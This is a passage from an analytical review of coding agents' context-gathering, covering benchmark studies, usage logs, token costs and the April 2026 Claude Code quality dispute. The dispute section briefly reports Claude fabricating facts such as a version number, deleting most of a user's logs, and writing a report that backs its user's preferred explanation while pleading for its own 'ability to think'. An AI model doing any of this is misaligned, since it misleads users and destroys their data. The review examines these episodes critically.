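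A scaffold can impose the order of the work. Agentless, one of the designs that Ma and colleagues discuss, narrows the location of the bug from file to function to line and then generates a fix, without letting the model decide when to stop searching. One step in such a pipeline can be a whole stage of work, so its step counts aren't comparable with those of ordinary agents. The scaffold alone doesn't determine a run's type, however. With weak models, mini-swe-agent produced short runs resembling the compact, linear type, but with strong models it produced long ones.

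The types are only loosely separated. Ma and colleagues report a silhouette score of 0.32 for five clusters, on a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups. Four clusters scored better, at 0.40, but the researchers kept five because four would have merged the front-loaded configurations with other compact ones, a distinction they considered too useful to lose. The exact number of types is therefore a choice, but the range from 0.18 to 0.96 is solid evidence that agents differ in when they gather context.

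A late first edit is easy to confuse with high front-loading. nilenso uses "front-load" for GPT-5's habit of reading a lot before it edits, but that habit can lower the front-loading score that Ma and colleagues define, which is the share of context-gathering steps that fall in the first quarter of a run. Suppose an agent takes 60 steps, spends the first 30 gathering context, and gathers none after that. It makes its first edit just over halfway through the run, but only 15 of its 30 gathering steps fall in the first quarter, so its front-loading is 0.5. If it had stopped gathering after 15 steps and spent the other 45 editing and testing, its first edit would have come much earlier and its front-loading would be 1.0. GPT-5 also kept reading and searching until the end of its runs, which would reduce its score further.

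Almost all agents gather context before their first change. Ma and colleagues wanted to compare runs in which the agent did this with runs in which it didn't, but they could do so for only 40 configurations. In most of the others, the behaviour hardly varied between runs, presumably because the agent nearly always gathered context first.

### Long stretches and repeated reads

The same share of gathering can come in short bursts or long stretches. TraceProbe flags a run if it contains at least ten searches or file reads in a row, with no file change, test or other check between them. Shu and colleagues found such a stretch in 45.2% of the 2,500 runs on SWE-bench Verified and in 65.0% of the same five agents' runs on the 266 Python tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

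They call this pattern a "search loop", but an agent can meet the rule without going in circles, for example by opening ten different files, each for the first time. Long stretches occurred in 34.2% of runs on tasks that human reviewers expected an engineer to finish in under 15 minutes, and in 67.6% of runs on tasks expected to take over an hour. Hard tasks therefore probably require some of these long stretches.

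TraceProbe measures repetition separately. In 10.1% of the SWE-bench Verified runs, the agent made the same search at least twice within ten actions. In 37.0%, it read the same file at least three times within ten actions without changing it in between. Such repeated reading was slightly less common on SWE-bench Pro, at 30.3% of runs, even though long stretches were more common. On the harder tasks, agents apparently looked in more places rather than just returning to the same ones.

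Another rule covers runs with at least five code reads in which at least four of the files never appear in a later editing step. By the published figures for solved and unsolved tasks, about 41% of runs met it. Shu and colleagues treat this result as exploratory because it depends on labels from a language model. They call the pattern "fruitless exploration", but that name is too strong because a file the agent never edits can still lead it to the bug, as `reports/export.py` did in the Auckland example.

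*SWE-Trail* counts repeated reads directly. Its two versions of the Ling model averaged between 14.5 and 16.4 repeated reads per run, in runs that averaged between 75 and 85 actions, or about one repeated read for every five actions. Both versions had learned from runs by another model, GLM-5.1. Those runs had almost the same proportion, with 7.0 to 7.6 repeated reads in about 40 to 41 actions.

Some of these reads returned text that the agent had not seen before. *SWE-Trail* counts every access to a file after the first as a repeat, whichever lines the agent asks for. Reading a 1,000-line file in five parts would count as one new read and four repeats, even though no line appears twice. Partial reads are common. In the nilenso runs, calls to the editor for a specific range of lines made up 48% of Sonnet 4.5's reads and 39% of GPT-5's.

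Rereading after an edit can also be sensible. The text the agent saw earlier is out of date, and line numbers below the edit may have shifted. Many editing tools replace an exact piece of text, so a second edit to the same place fails if the agent works from the old version. An edit can also be applied successfully but land in the wrong function or have the wrong indentation, which is a serious error in Python. In the Auckland example, the agent could have reopened `utils/dates.py` after step 6 to check `format_day` before running the tests. The log would then have shown a repeated read that served a purpose. Rereading also makes sense when a test fails after an edit, because the changed code is usually the first place to look.

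*SWE-Trail* includes rereads that follow a change in its total, so one action in five is an upper limit on waste from rereading. The TraceProbe rule excludes these rereads if the change was to the same file, which makes its 37.0% a better sign of avoidable repetition. But the rule matches reads by file path, so an agent that reads a long file in three parts still triggers it. Neither source separately counts rereads that returned the same unchanged lines, which are the most likely to be unnecessary.

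### When the code is harder to follow

An agent can make many reads but view only a few files. Li and colleagues counted the distinct files whose contents agents viewed when eight models ran in mini-swe-agent on SWE-bench Verified. The average was 4.8 files per run. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 2.2 and GPT-5 averaged 2.8, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 17.3. In more than half of the tasks GPT-5 solved, it viewed the contents of only one file.

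The researchers suspected that agents could manage with so few files because file names and import statements gave the location away. To test this, they built REPOMIRAGE, a version of the benchmark in which the programs behave as before but are harder to navigate. They made three kinds of change:

- They replaced direct imports of outside libraries with a chain of four intermediate files.
- They renamed the file that needed fixing, put a wrapper in its old place and added similar-looking decoys nearby.
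- They moved constants out of the code into separate data files.

The original tests still passed on the altered programs, and the known fixes still worked.

On the altered code, the average number of files rose from 4.8 to 13.2. The share of steps before the first edit also rose for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, the two models whose logs Li and colleagues analysed in detail. The tasks and the scaffold were the same, so the extra gathering came from how the code was arranged. It didn't fully make up for the missing clues, as the average resolve rate across the eight models fell from 66.8% to 49.8%.

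After a gathering action, the agents were more likely than before to gather again and less likely to edit. Li and colleagues call this change "exploration drift". They think the agents found more information but had trouble using it to make a decision.

The change in those probabilities is weak evidence for that view, because a longer search lowers the probability of moving on to an edit whether or not the agent is confused. If an agent needs four gathering actions before an edit, 25% of them are followed by an edit. If the altered code forces it to take 12, the figure falls to 8%, even if all 12 were necessary.

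A second experiment supports the researchers' interpretation better. It used harder tasks built on the altered code, such as restoring a missing link in a chain of imports. The researchers gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 a general description of what the wrappers, decoys and intermediate files were for, but didn't say which file to change. GPT-5's success rate rose from 11.1% to 81.9% on restoring import chains, and from 35.9% to 60.6% on tasks that required it to tell the real file from the decoys. The agents could already open all the relevant files without the description, so much of their difficulty was in understanding how the files fitted together. But the description also gave them facts they would otherwise have had to work out by reading, so the experiment can't show how much of their earlier gathering was unnecessary.

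## Gathering in everyday use and what it costs

A benchmark run starts with an empty history and ends with one fix. In everyday use, people ask follow-up questions, return to a session hours later, and sometimes want an explanation instead of a change. Two large collections of logs from 2026 record this kind of use.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) covers 4,265 sessions with 432,510 tool calls from 43 developers. The sessions come from the group's own daily use of Claude Code and Codex between September 2025 and June 2026. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analyses a sample of 774.7 million tool calls from the coding agent in GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. The sample comes from 3.2 million users in the United States during one week of June 2026. It includes tool names, times and token counts, but no code or commands.

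| Agent and source | Reading files | Searching, listing and web | Shell commands | Changing files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Zhu and colleagues | 22.8% | 5.3% | 47.0% | 15.7% |
| Codex, Zhu and colleagues | No separate tool | No separate tool | 69.1% | 8.3% |
| GitHub Copilot, Liu and colleagues | 35.0% | 15.0% | 17.0% | 19.2% |

The sum of the first two columns is a lower limit for the context-gathering share, because agents also read and search through the shell. Adding all shell commands gives an upper limit. Copilot's share is between 50% and 67%, which fits the figure of roughly half from benchmark runs. Claude Code's is between 28% and 75%. It would be about 44% if a third of Claude Code's shell commands gathered context, and about 52% if half did.

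Tool names show almost nothing about how much Codex reads, because it does nearly all its reading through the shell. Another 21.7% of its calls went to `write_stdin`, which mostly waits for a running command to finish. Including these calls in the total lowers the share of every other kind of call.

Claude Code made 1.8 reads for each call to its editing tool, or 1.5 if calls that write a whole file also count as changes. Copilot made 1.8 reads for each change of any kind. These ratios exclude files that the agents read or changed through the shell.

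### Inside the shell commands

The TraceLab project has since enlarged its collection to 743,819 tool calls, of which 423,280 ran shell commands. The project's website, SyFI TraceLab, counts about 1.3 million program runs in these commands. The most common program was `echo`, at 18.1%, which agents mainly use to print labels and progress messages. The search programs `grep` (10.1%) and `rg` (3.0%) were also among those run, as were `sed` (9.1%), `head` (6.4%) and `tail` (4.2%).

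The five programs for searching and slicing files make up 32.8% of the agents' program runs, or 40% with `echo` left out. Others such as `ls`, `find` and `cat` would raise the total somewhat. These figures don't fully support the website's description of the agents' shell work as "overwhelmingly reading, searching, and slicing files".

Many of these runs also didn't open a file. Agents often join programs into a pipeline, where each program works on the output of the one before. For example, `pytest | grep FAILED | head -5` runs a project's tests and prints the first five failures. This adds one run each to the totals for `grep` and `head`, although the agent was checking its work and read no source file. A single search piped through `head` also counts as two runs, and some of the `sed` runs may have been edits.

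The combined percentages mostly reflect Claude Code, which accounts for 69% of the program runs but only 37% of the shell calls because it started 5.6 programs per call, compared with 1.5 for Codex. `sed` made up 25.0% of Codex's program runs and `rg` 9.6%, while Claude Code relied more on `grep` (14.3%) and `head` (8.5%).

### Requests that need no edit

Liu and colleagues also grouped Copilot's turns by what happened in them. A turn is one user message and everything the agent does in response. In 30.5% of turns, the agent made a long series of reads and searches. Another 13.2% were mainly reading, with little change to the code, and 20.2% used no tools. The largest group of users (41.7%) mostly had the agent read and search, for example to explore an unfamiliar codebase or look up how to call a function.

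For these users, gathering context is often the whole task. If someone asks how a program handles logins, a good run may consist entirely of searches and reads, so its context-gathering share would be 100% even with no unnecessary exploration. Everyday logs contain many such requests, while every SWE-bench task requires a change to the code.

Long sessions have the opposite effect. Sessions in TraceLab contained 9.2 requests on average, although more than half had only one. By the second request, the files from the first are usually still in the prompt, so the agent may be able to edit straight away, whereas a benchmark agent has to find everything from the beginning. Because these two differences shift the share of gathering in opposite directions, the similar shares in Copilot and in benchmark runs may be partly a coincidence.

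### From steps to money

Users who pay by the token pay for the whole prompt at each step, including the results of all earlier steps. A file that an agent opens early can therefore cost more than the same file opened late, so the share of steps spent on gathering isn't the same as its share of the bill.

Suppose an agent reads a 5,000-token file at step 5 of a 50-step run. The file's text is in the prompt from step 6 to step 50, so the scaffold sends it 45 times, for a total of 225,000 tokens.

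Most of these tokens are cheap because of prompt caching. The provider stores its processed version of the prompt, and if the next prompt begins with the same text, it charges much less for that part. Zhu and colleagues list the prices for Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 as $6.25 per million tokens for text that enters the cache and $0.50 for text already in it. The cost of one read is then:

cost = k × [w + (n − i − 1) × c]

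Here k is the length of the file in tokens, i the step at which the agent reads it, n the total number of steps, w the price of putting a token into the cache, and c the price of a cached token. In the example, the file costs 3 cents the first time and 11 cents for the other 44 times combined, which is 14 cents in total. Reading it at step 45 instead would have cost 4 cents. Without caching, at the normal input price of $5 per million tokens, the early read would have cost $1.13.

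The formula assumes that the file stays in the prompt and the cache doesn't expire. The file drops out of the prompt when the scaffold summarises the history, and it isn't resent after that unless the agent reads it again. Summarising happened in 9.7% of TraceLab sessions and 7.8% of Copilot sessions, and in Copilot it typically shrank the prompt by 73%.

Each step also has a cost that doesn't depend on what the agent reads. At the median Claude step in TraceLab, the model received 126,180 cached tokens and 857 new ones and wrote 252. At the Opus prices, with output at $25 per million tokens, that comes to 7.5 cents, of which 6.3 cents is for the cached text. A search that finds nothing would cost almost as much. If an agent opens three files in one step, its history is billed once instead of three times, but its context-gathering share is the same. Agents rarely combine tool calls this way.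 TraceLab's average was 1.2 tool calls per step, and 93% of Copilot's batches of tool calls contained only one.

SyFI TraceLab used the enlarged collection to work out where the money went at the list prices of July 2026:

| Part of the bill | Share of cost |
|---|---|
| Resent context, at the cached price | 58.6% |
| New input | 30.5% |
| Output, including reasoning | 11.0% |

In the original collection, only 19.0% of the "new input" tokens had never been in the prompt before. The rest was mainly older text that the provider had to process again, often because the user had paused. Cached text started to disappear after pauses of more than five minutes, and almost none was left after an hour. If the user in the example had taken a long lunch break halfway through, the 5,000-token file would have cost another 3 cents at the next step instead of a quarter of a cent.

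These figures don't separate gathering from other work. The resent context includes the scaffold's instructions, the user's messages, test output and the model's own writing. About 93% of the truly new tokens arrived at steps that followed a tool call, so tool results supplied most of the material that came from outside the model, but those results can be long error logs as well as files.

Copilot's logs have the same limit. Messages from tool calls made up 28% of prompt tokens, conversation history 48%, the system prompt 14%, and repository instructions and other context 10%. The 28% includes output from builds and tests, and the history may contain more tool results from earlier turns, so the share of tokens that came from gathering could be lower or higher than 28%. Liu and colleagues also give the token total as 95 trillion in one place and 44.9 trillion in another, so their percentages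 are safer to use than their totals.

Reading a file adds little waiting time in itself. Copilot's file-reading tool usually returned in well under a second, and most of the delay comes from the model call that follows, which took a median of 5.3 seconds. Terminal commands in Copilot took much longer, at 68 seconds on average, and builds took 78. In TraceLab, calls that lasted more than a minute made up 4% of all tool calls but 85% of the time spent on tools.

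### The Claude Code dispute of April 2026

Users also complain that agents gather too little context. In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD (PC Gamer, *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'*), posted an issue on Claude Code's GitHub page claiming that the agent had started to edit code without reading enough of it first. The post drew wide attention, and according to Clubic's *AMD tire à vue sur Anthropic*, Laurenzo's team had already switched to another provider.

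*Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (benvanik, 2026) covers 6,852 Claude Code session files and 234,760 tool calls from four projects. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the full report, which was published from Ben Vanik's account. *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026), a blog post about the dispute, credits the data analysis to Vanik.

| Period in 2026 | Reads per edit | Reads, share of tool calls | Edits, share of tool calls | Edits to files not recently read |
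|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 30 to February 12 ("good") | 6.6 | 46.5% | 7.1% | 6.2% |
| February 13 to March 7 ("transition") | 2.8 | 37.7% | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| March 8 to March 23 ("degraded") | 2.0 | 31.0% | 15.4% | 33.7% |

The report attributes the change to the model thinking less. Claude Code's logs store a signature with each block of thinking, and in 7,146 blocks the length of the signature closely matched the length of the text. The report uses the signatures to estimate that the median block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 in late February and 600 after March 12. Between March 5 and March 12, Anthropic also stopped showing the thinking, so users could no longer check it directly.

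Boris Cherny (bcherny) of the Claude Code team replied around April 6 that hiding the thinking changed only the display, not how much the model thought. Two other changes could have affected the amount of thinking. Anthropic made "adaptive thinking" the default when it launched Opus 4.6 on February 9, letting the model decide how long to think at each turn. On March 3, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. Cherny advised users who wanted more thinking to raise the effort setting.

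Another user submitted five sessions that had run at high effort throughout. Cherny found that the model had done no reasoning in the turns where it made up facts, such as a version number. The lower default couldn't explain those errors. Cherny suspected adaptive thinking and suggested turning it off while the team investigated. Fortune (2026) reported that some users said they felt "gaslit" by the company's response.

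On April 23, the company published Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traces the complaints to three changes:

- From March 4 to April 7, the default reasoning effort was medium instead of high. Anthropic had found slightly worse results and much shorter waits in its own tests, and later called the decision the wrong tradeoff.
- From March 26 to April 10, a bug affected sessions that had been idle for over an hour. It deleted the model's older reasoning at every later turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself.
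- From April 16 to April 20, an instruction told the model to keep its text between tool calls to 25 words. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for Opus 4.6 and 4.7.

Anthropic doesn't discuss the read-to-edit ratio, and adaptive thinking isn't among the three causes it identifies. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* finds that the symptoms Laurenzo reported "align closely" with those causes, but the dates don't support this for the ratio.

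### What could have lowered the ratio

Vanik's report also gives the ratio week by week:

| Week starting | Reads per edit |
|---|---|
| January 26 | 21.8 |
| February 2 | 6.3 |
| February 9 | 5.2 |
| February 16 | 2.8 |
| February 23 | 3.2 |
| March 2 | 2.5 |
| March 9 | 2.2 |
| March 16 | 1.7 |
| March 23 | 2.0 |
| March 30 | 1.6 |

The ratio had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of February 16, about two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort. That change could have contributed to the later decline from about 3 to 2, but not to the much larger drop before it. The data end on April 1, so the March 26 bug overlaps with only the last few days, and the April 16 instruction came too late to affect them.

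Adaptive thinking fits the timing better, since it became the default on February 9. But Opus 4.6 launched at the same time, so the "good" period probably includes work by an older model, and the report doesn't give separate ratios for the two. Even if a drop coincided exactly with the launch, it could come from differences in the new model's behavior rather than from shorter thinking. These logs can't be used to separate the two causes, but controlled tests can vary reasoning effort while keeping the model and tasks fixed.

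The team's way of working changed too. In February, Vanik ran one to three sessions at a time on two parts of a compiler project. In early March, he ran five to ten or more across ten projects. Agents started by other agents made 26% of the requests to the model that month. New projects bring different tasks, and a team that moves from studying a codebase to writing a lot of new code will make more edits per read with any model.

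There is also little data from the "good" period. In those two weeks, the agent made 72 edits to files it hadn't recently read. The report gives this as 6.2% of all edits, which implies a total of only about 1,160, compared with about 14,900 for the "degraded" period by the same calculation. Claude had accidentally deleted most of the January logs, which held much of Vanik's work, and the ratio was unstable in the remaining weeks, so it is hard to know whether 6.6 was normal for this team.

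Some of the report's numbers are hard to reconcile. The percentages imply about 16,000 tool calls during the "good" period, but a table of monthly usage lists fewer than 1,600 requests to the model for January and February combined. That would be ten or more tool calls per request, compared with 1.2 per step in TraceLab. The two counts probably come from different logs, or some requests are missing.

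Reads still made up 31.0% of tool calls in the "degraded" period, even though the report claims that the model "stopped reading code before modifying it". That share is about the same as in the benchmark runs of Claude and GPT models that Badertdinov and Golubev analysed. The ratio of reads to edits fell by 70% mainly because the share of edits more than doubled. If edits had stayed at 7.1% of tool calls, the drop in reads would have lowered the ratio from 6.6 to 4.4.

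A ratio of 2.0 isn't unusual either. Claude Code made 1.8 reads per edit in TraceLab, where the most common Claude model was the newer Opus 4.7, so 6.6 is high by comparison. Still, 2.0 may not have been enough for Laurenzo's team, which worked on compilers and graphics drivers with long lists of project rules and may have needed more reading than average.

A model wrote the report, which matters more for its explanations than for its counts. Anyone with the logs can recount reads and edits, but the claim that shorter thinking caused the change is an interpretation, written by a model for a user who already believed it. The report ends with a plea in Claude's voice for Anthropic to restore its "ability to think". Claude can't tell from the inside how deeply it is thinking, as it also acknowledges there, so the fact that it wrote the report adds no evidence about the cause.

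The share of edits to files that the agent hadn't recently read is better evidence for the complaint than the ratio, because it links each edit to the file the agent needed to see. That share rose from 6.2% to 33.7%, though some of these edits could be harmless, such as edits to a file the agent had read much earlier in the session. Over the same periods, the user's interruptions rose from 0.9 to 5.9 per thousand tool calls. These figures suggest that the agent was more often acting on too little context, though the user may also have interrupted more often because the new sessions involved different work.

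## What raises or lowers the share

In benchmark runs, researchers can change an agent's reasoning effort, model or scaffold while keeping the tasks the same. At higher effort, agents in these runs gather much more context, but the share of their work spent on it changes far less because they also take more actions of other kinds.

### Reasoning effort

Badertdinov and Golubev ran Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code on the same 110 Python tasks at four effort levels, twice per task at each level.

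| Effort | All actions | Exploring and reading | File changes | Context-gathering share | Reads per file change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 31.3 | 14.4 | 5.4 | 46% | 1.17 |
| Medium | 35.5 | 17.8 | 6.1 | 50% | 1.35 |
| High | 39.8 | Not published | Not published | Not published | 1.40 |
| Highest | 54.4 | 27.1 | 8.3 | 50% | 1.64 |

The last two columns come from dividing published figures, with totals that include malformed calls.

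Raising effort from low to the highest level added 23.0 actions per run. Of these, 12.7 (55%) were for exploring or reading, and 3.0 were for changing files. Test runs rose only from 4.7 to 5.4, which could be due to chance.

Exploring and reading nearly doubled, yet the share rose by only four points. The arithmetic explains why:

new share = (G + m × A) / (N + A)

Before the change, 14.4 of 31.3 actions gathered context. The change added 23.0 actions, 55% of which gathered context, so the new share is (14.4 + 0.55 × 23.0) / (31.3 + 23.0), or about 50%. If 55% of any further actions also gathered context, the share would never pass 55%, however long the runs became.

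All of the rise in the share came between low and medium effort, where 3.4 of the 4.2 added actions gathered context. Between medium and the highest effort, about half of the added actions did.

GPT-5.5 in the SWE-agent-like scaffold behaved similarly. Between medium and the highest effort, its runs grew from 24.2 to 43.4 actions. File reads stayed at about 27% of actions, so they rose from roughly 6 to 12 per run. File changes rose only from about 4 to 5 per run, so reads per change increased from 1.7 to 2.5.

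Most of the extra gathering by Opus 4.8 probably came before the work was finished. Badertdinov and Golubev counted the actions that followed the last successful change to the program's code or the last passing test, whichever came later. Opus 4.8 took 6.1 such actions at low effort and 5.6 at the highest. But this measure can miss unnecessary gathering. If an agent opened ten irrelevant files and then reran a passing test, the measure would count none of those reads.

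Claude Code users reported that reads per edit fell from 6.6 to 2.0 in early 2026, when Anthropic also lowered the default effort from high to medium. In this test, the same change lowers the ratio from 1.40 to 1.35, about 3%. Going from the highest effort to low would lower it by 29%, compared with the 70% fall in the users' logs. The users were working with a different model and on different tasks, but effort would need to have had a much larger effect there to explain most of the fall.

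### Model and scaffold

Ma and colleagues find that the scaffold usually affects how agents behave more than the model does. But Mehtiyev and Assunção, in *Beyond Resolution Rates*, call the model the primary driver of both behaviour and success.

Ma and colleagues took three models that developers had each run in six to eight scaffolds. They measured the scaffold's effect with eta squared (η²), computed on ranks. To apply it to the context-gathering share, for example, they would order all of one model's runs by their share and number them from lowest to highest. Then:

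η² = variation between the scaffolds' average ranks / total variation in ranks

An η² of 0 means the scaffolds have the same average rank, and a value near 1 means a run's rank can be predicted almost exactly from its scaffold. Suppose a model has three runs in scaffold A and three in scaffold B. If A's runs take ranks 1, 2 and 3 and B's take 4, 5 and 6, η² is 13.5/17.5, or 0.77. If A's take 1, 3 and 5 and B's take 2, 4 and 6, it is 1.5/17.5, or 0.09.

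Across nine measures of behaviour and three models, η² ranged from 0.17 to 0.90. The median was 0.78 for Claude 4 Sonnet, 0.56 for GPT-4o and 0.33 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By a common convention, an η² of 0.14 or more counts as a large effect. When the researchers matched runs of the same model on the same tasks, the scaffolds still differed clearly in 84.5% to 95.5% of comparisons, so differences in the tasks can't explain the effect.

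In three of the four types of run that the researchers could compare, the scaffold explained more of the variation than the model in 38 of 45 comparisons. Among configurations with long, exploratory runs, however, the model explained more in 12 of 18, with a median η² of 0.28 against 0.08 for the scaffold.

Mehtiyev and Assunção base their conclusion mostly on which tasks agents solved. Within SWE-agent, changing the model moved the resolve rate by up to 51.5 percentage points. They put the effect of changing the scaffold at 3.8 points, the difference between SWE-agent and OpenHands when both ran Claude 4 Sonnet. But in their results, the same model had a resolve rate 10.2 points higher in a scaffold from the company EPAM than in SWE-agent, so the scaffold's effect on success can be larger than 3.8 points.

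They also found that two agents with the same model had the same result on 71% to 93% of tasks, and two with the same scaffold on 47% to 88%. Differences in the models' ability explain part of this gap. In SWE-agent, Claude 3 Opus solved 15.1% of tasks and Claude 4 Sonnet 66.6%, so they could agree on at most 48.5% of tasks, however similarly they worked. Even agents that solve the same tasks can read very different amounts of code.

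Their evidence on behaviour is more mixed. SWE-agent's instructions to the model are 350 characters long, while OpenHands' are 5,602 and prescribe a detailed workflow. Claude 4 Sonnet still took a similar number of steps in both (medians of 56 and 60) and did a similar amount of checking. But it searched more in OpenHands and wrote more reproduction scripts in SWE-agent, so the scaffold affected how it gathered information.

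The two conclusions are compatible because the model can largely determine which tasks an agent solves while the scaffold determines much of how the agent works on them. Each study's choice of agents also affects its result. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared models as far apart as GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, which makes the model's influence look large. The scaffolds in Ma and colleagues' data range from open-ended loops to fixed pipelines, which makes the scaffold's influence look large. Ma and colleagues also treat a scaffold as a bundle of tools, prompt and settings, so their results don't show which part matters.

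For recent agents, the scaffold may have little effect on the share of actions that are file reads. Badertdinov and Golubev ran Opus 4.8 at high effort on the same 110 tasks in two scaffolds. Reads made up 25.8% of its actions in the SWE-agent-like scaffold and 23.9% in Claude Code. The share varied more across the seven Claude and GPT models they ran in the SWE-agent-like scaffold, from 25.8% to 32.3%. The scaffold comparison covers only one model and two scaffolds, and it leaves out searching and listing.

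*VulnGym* makes a similar comparison for security work. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the model, reading was the most common action in Claude Code, mini-swe-agent and OpenHands. The agents listed folders mostly at the start and searched throughout. The scaffolds differed more in the remaining actions. OpenHands runs had many more failed calls, especially early on, and mini-swe-agent runs had more commands not listed in the prompt. These extra actions can lower the context-gathering share by adding to the total.

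### The size of the task

Mehtiyev and Assunção found no sign that agents read more before a large change than before a small one. For six agents, they plotted when the first edit came against the number of lines in the known fix. Whatever the size of the fix, Claude 3 Opus in SWE-agent started editing immediately, and Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands started at about step 9.5. The share of steps spent on checking also stayed almost constant, at 35% to 37% for the stronger agents.

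The result for the first edit may partly reflect how they measured it. Their analysis of how agents begin covers only the first ten steps, and 9.5 is close to that limit. If they counted any first edit after step 10 as step 10, an agent that waited until step 15 on small fixes and step 30 on large ones would appear not to adapt. In the runs that nilenso analysed, first edits typically came well after step 10.

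The number of changed lines is also a poor guide to how much an agent has to find out, because a short fix can require understanding several parts of a program. Mehtiyev and Assunção found 12 tasks that no agent solved, though each required changing at most ten lines in one file. In one, the plotting library Matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a program saved and reloaded it. The known fix changes three lines in the code that saves the figure. The best agent found the right file and understood the doubling, but edited four other files that control how figures appear on screen.

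All 19 agents did take more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. This suggests that agents may adjust their gathering as they run into difficulties, even if they don't plan a large change at the start. Li and colleagues' results on code that is harder to navigate suggest the same.

### Prompts and instruction files

Users can also tell an agent to read more. nilenso examined sessions in which the software maintainer Mario Zechner worked through GitHub issues with the coding agent Pi. Each session began with a prompt to read all related code files in full, trace the cause of the problem and propose a solution, but not to implement it until asked.

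First edits came later in these sessions than in the benchmark runs, at 47% of the way through instead of 35% for the Claude models and 63% instead of 50% for the GPT models. The company thinks the prompt probably made the models spend longer on analysis, but it notes that the models and the scaffold had changed and that a person was now steering the work.

The step counts make the prompt's effect even less certain. The maintainer's sessions averaged 30.9 steps with Claude and 40.6 with GPT, so the first edits came at around steps 15 and 26, compared with around steps 27 and 30 in the benchmark runs. Measured in steps, the agents started editing earlier in the maintainer's sessions, and the percentages rose because those sessions were much shorter.

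The prompt may have had more influence on how the models read. Among reads that requested either a whole file or a range of lines, Claude requested whole files 34% of the time on the benchmark and 46% in the maintainer's sessions. For GPT, the figures were 46% on the benchmark and 60% in the sessions. Opening whole files takes fewer reads, so the instruction could even lower the context-gathering share.

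Project instruction files such as CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md could save an agent some searching, because they typically describe how the code is organised, how to run the tests and which conventions to follow.

In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this on 138 tasks from 12 projects whose developers had written such files. They ran each agent with no file, with a model-generated file, and with the developers' own file.

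| Model and scaffold | Steps without a file | Steps with a generated file | Steps with the developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Claude Code | 40.7 | 46.5 | 45.3 |
| GPT-5.2 in Codex | 12.1 | 13.1 | 13.6 |
| GPT-5.1 mini in Codex | 40.6 | 46.9 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder in Qwen Code | 31.5 | 34.2 | 32.8 |

Both kinds of file made runs longer for every agent. In a separate test on 300 SWE-bench tasks, generated files added an average of 2.5 steps. Generated files raised costs by 20% to 23% across the two sets. The agents searched more, read more files and ran more tests. Because both gathering and testing increased, these results don't show whether the context-gathering share rose or fell.

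Instruction files didn't help agents find the right code sooner. Gloaguen and colleagues counted the steps before an agent first opened or changed a file that the real fix had modified. The count didn't fall meaningfully for any agent, and it rose significantly for GPT-5.1 mini. That model often searched for the instruction file and read it, sometimes more than once, although the scaffold had already put the file's text in the prompt.

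Part of the extra work came from agents following instructions in the files. When the researchers removed the advice on testing from generated files, GPT-5.2's average cost fell by 21% on the 138 tasks and 16% on SWE-bench. Removing the overview of the codebase had no statistically clear effect on cost. The files also repeated much of the projects' other documentation. When the researchers deleted that documentation, generated files did improve resolve rates, by 2.7% on average, so an overview may be more useful in a poorly documented project.

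*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) reports the opposite effect on efficiency. With an instruction file, average completion time fell from 163 to 130 seconds and the model wrote 20% fewer tokens. The text of files that an agent opens counts as input, so neither figure measures context gathering directly. Average input fell by 10%, but the median was unchanged or slightly higher. The lower average could therefore come from savings in a few very long runs, with no less reading in the typical run.

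A third test found almost no difference. Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran Claude Code and Codex on tasks from three projects. The agents received no instructions, the full context file in the prompt, or a set of reference pages they could open when needed. Codex averaged 32 tool calls in all three cases, and the number for Claude Code didn't change significantly either. The test used only 15 tasks for Claude Code and 17 for Codex, so it could have missed a modest effect.

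Khatri suggests that earlier tests may have disagreed because one used Codex and the other Claude. That can't be the full explanation, because Gloaguen and colleagues also ran Codex, with two models, and both took more steps with a file.

A file's contents may matter more than its presence. The file for one of Khatri's projects warned that the full test suite took over 20 minutes. Claude Code ran the full suite 3.7 times per run without the warning, 2.4 times with the file in the prompt, and 1.7 times with the reference pages. These figures come from only a few tasks and the difference could be chance, but such a warning could change the context-gathering share without affecting any reads. If an agent gathered context in 16 of its 32 actions, skipping two test runs would raise that share from 50% to 53%.

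### Vague and detailed requests

Unlike an instruction file, which describes a whole project, a request describes one task. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents react when the request is unclear. It took 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or producing a sales report, and used seven versions of each. One version was complete, and in each of the other six, the goal, the context or the constraints were ambiguous or missing. "Context" here means information such as which data source to use and how to submit the result. Five models attempted every version three times in each of four scaffolds, for a total of 20,160 runs.

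| Version of the task | Steps | Tokens | Runs that reached the five-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 7.2 | 106,900 | 3.9% |
| Ambiguous goal | 7.8 | 126,700 | 4.5% |
| Missing goal | 7.0 | 119,500 | 6.2% |
| Ambiguous context | 10.0 | 181,100 | 9.5% |
| Missing context | 9.3 | 166,000 | 7.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 8.1 | 125,900 | 4.2% |
| Missing constraints | 8.5 | 138,100 | 4.7% |

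Ambiguous context had the largest effect, raising the number of steps by 39% and tokens by 69%. The true increase may be larger, because the time limit cut off more of the runs with ambiguous context.

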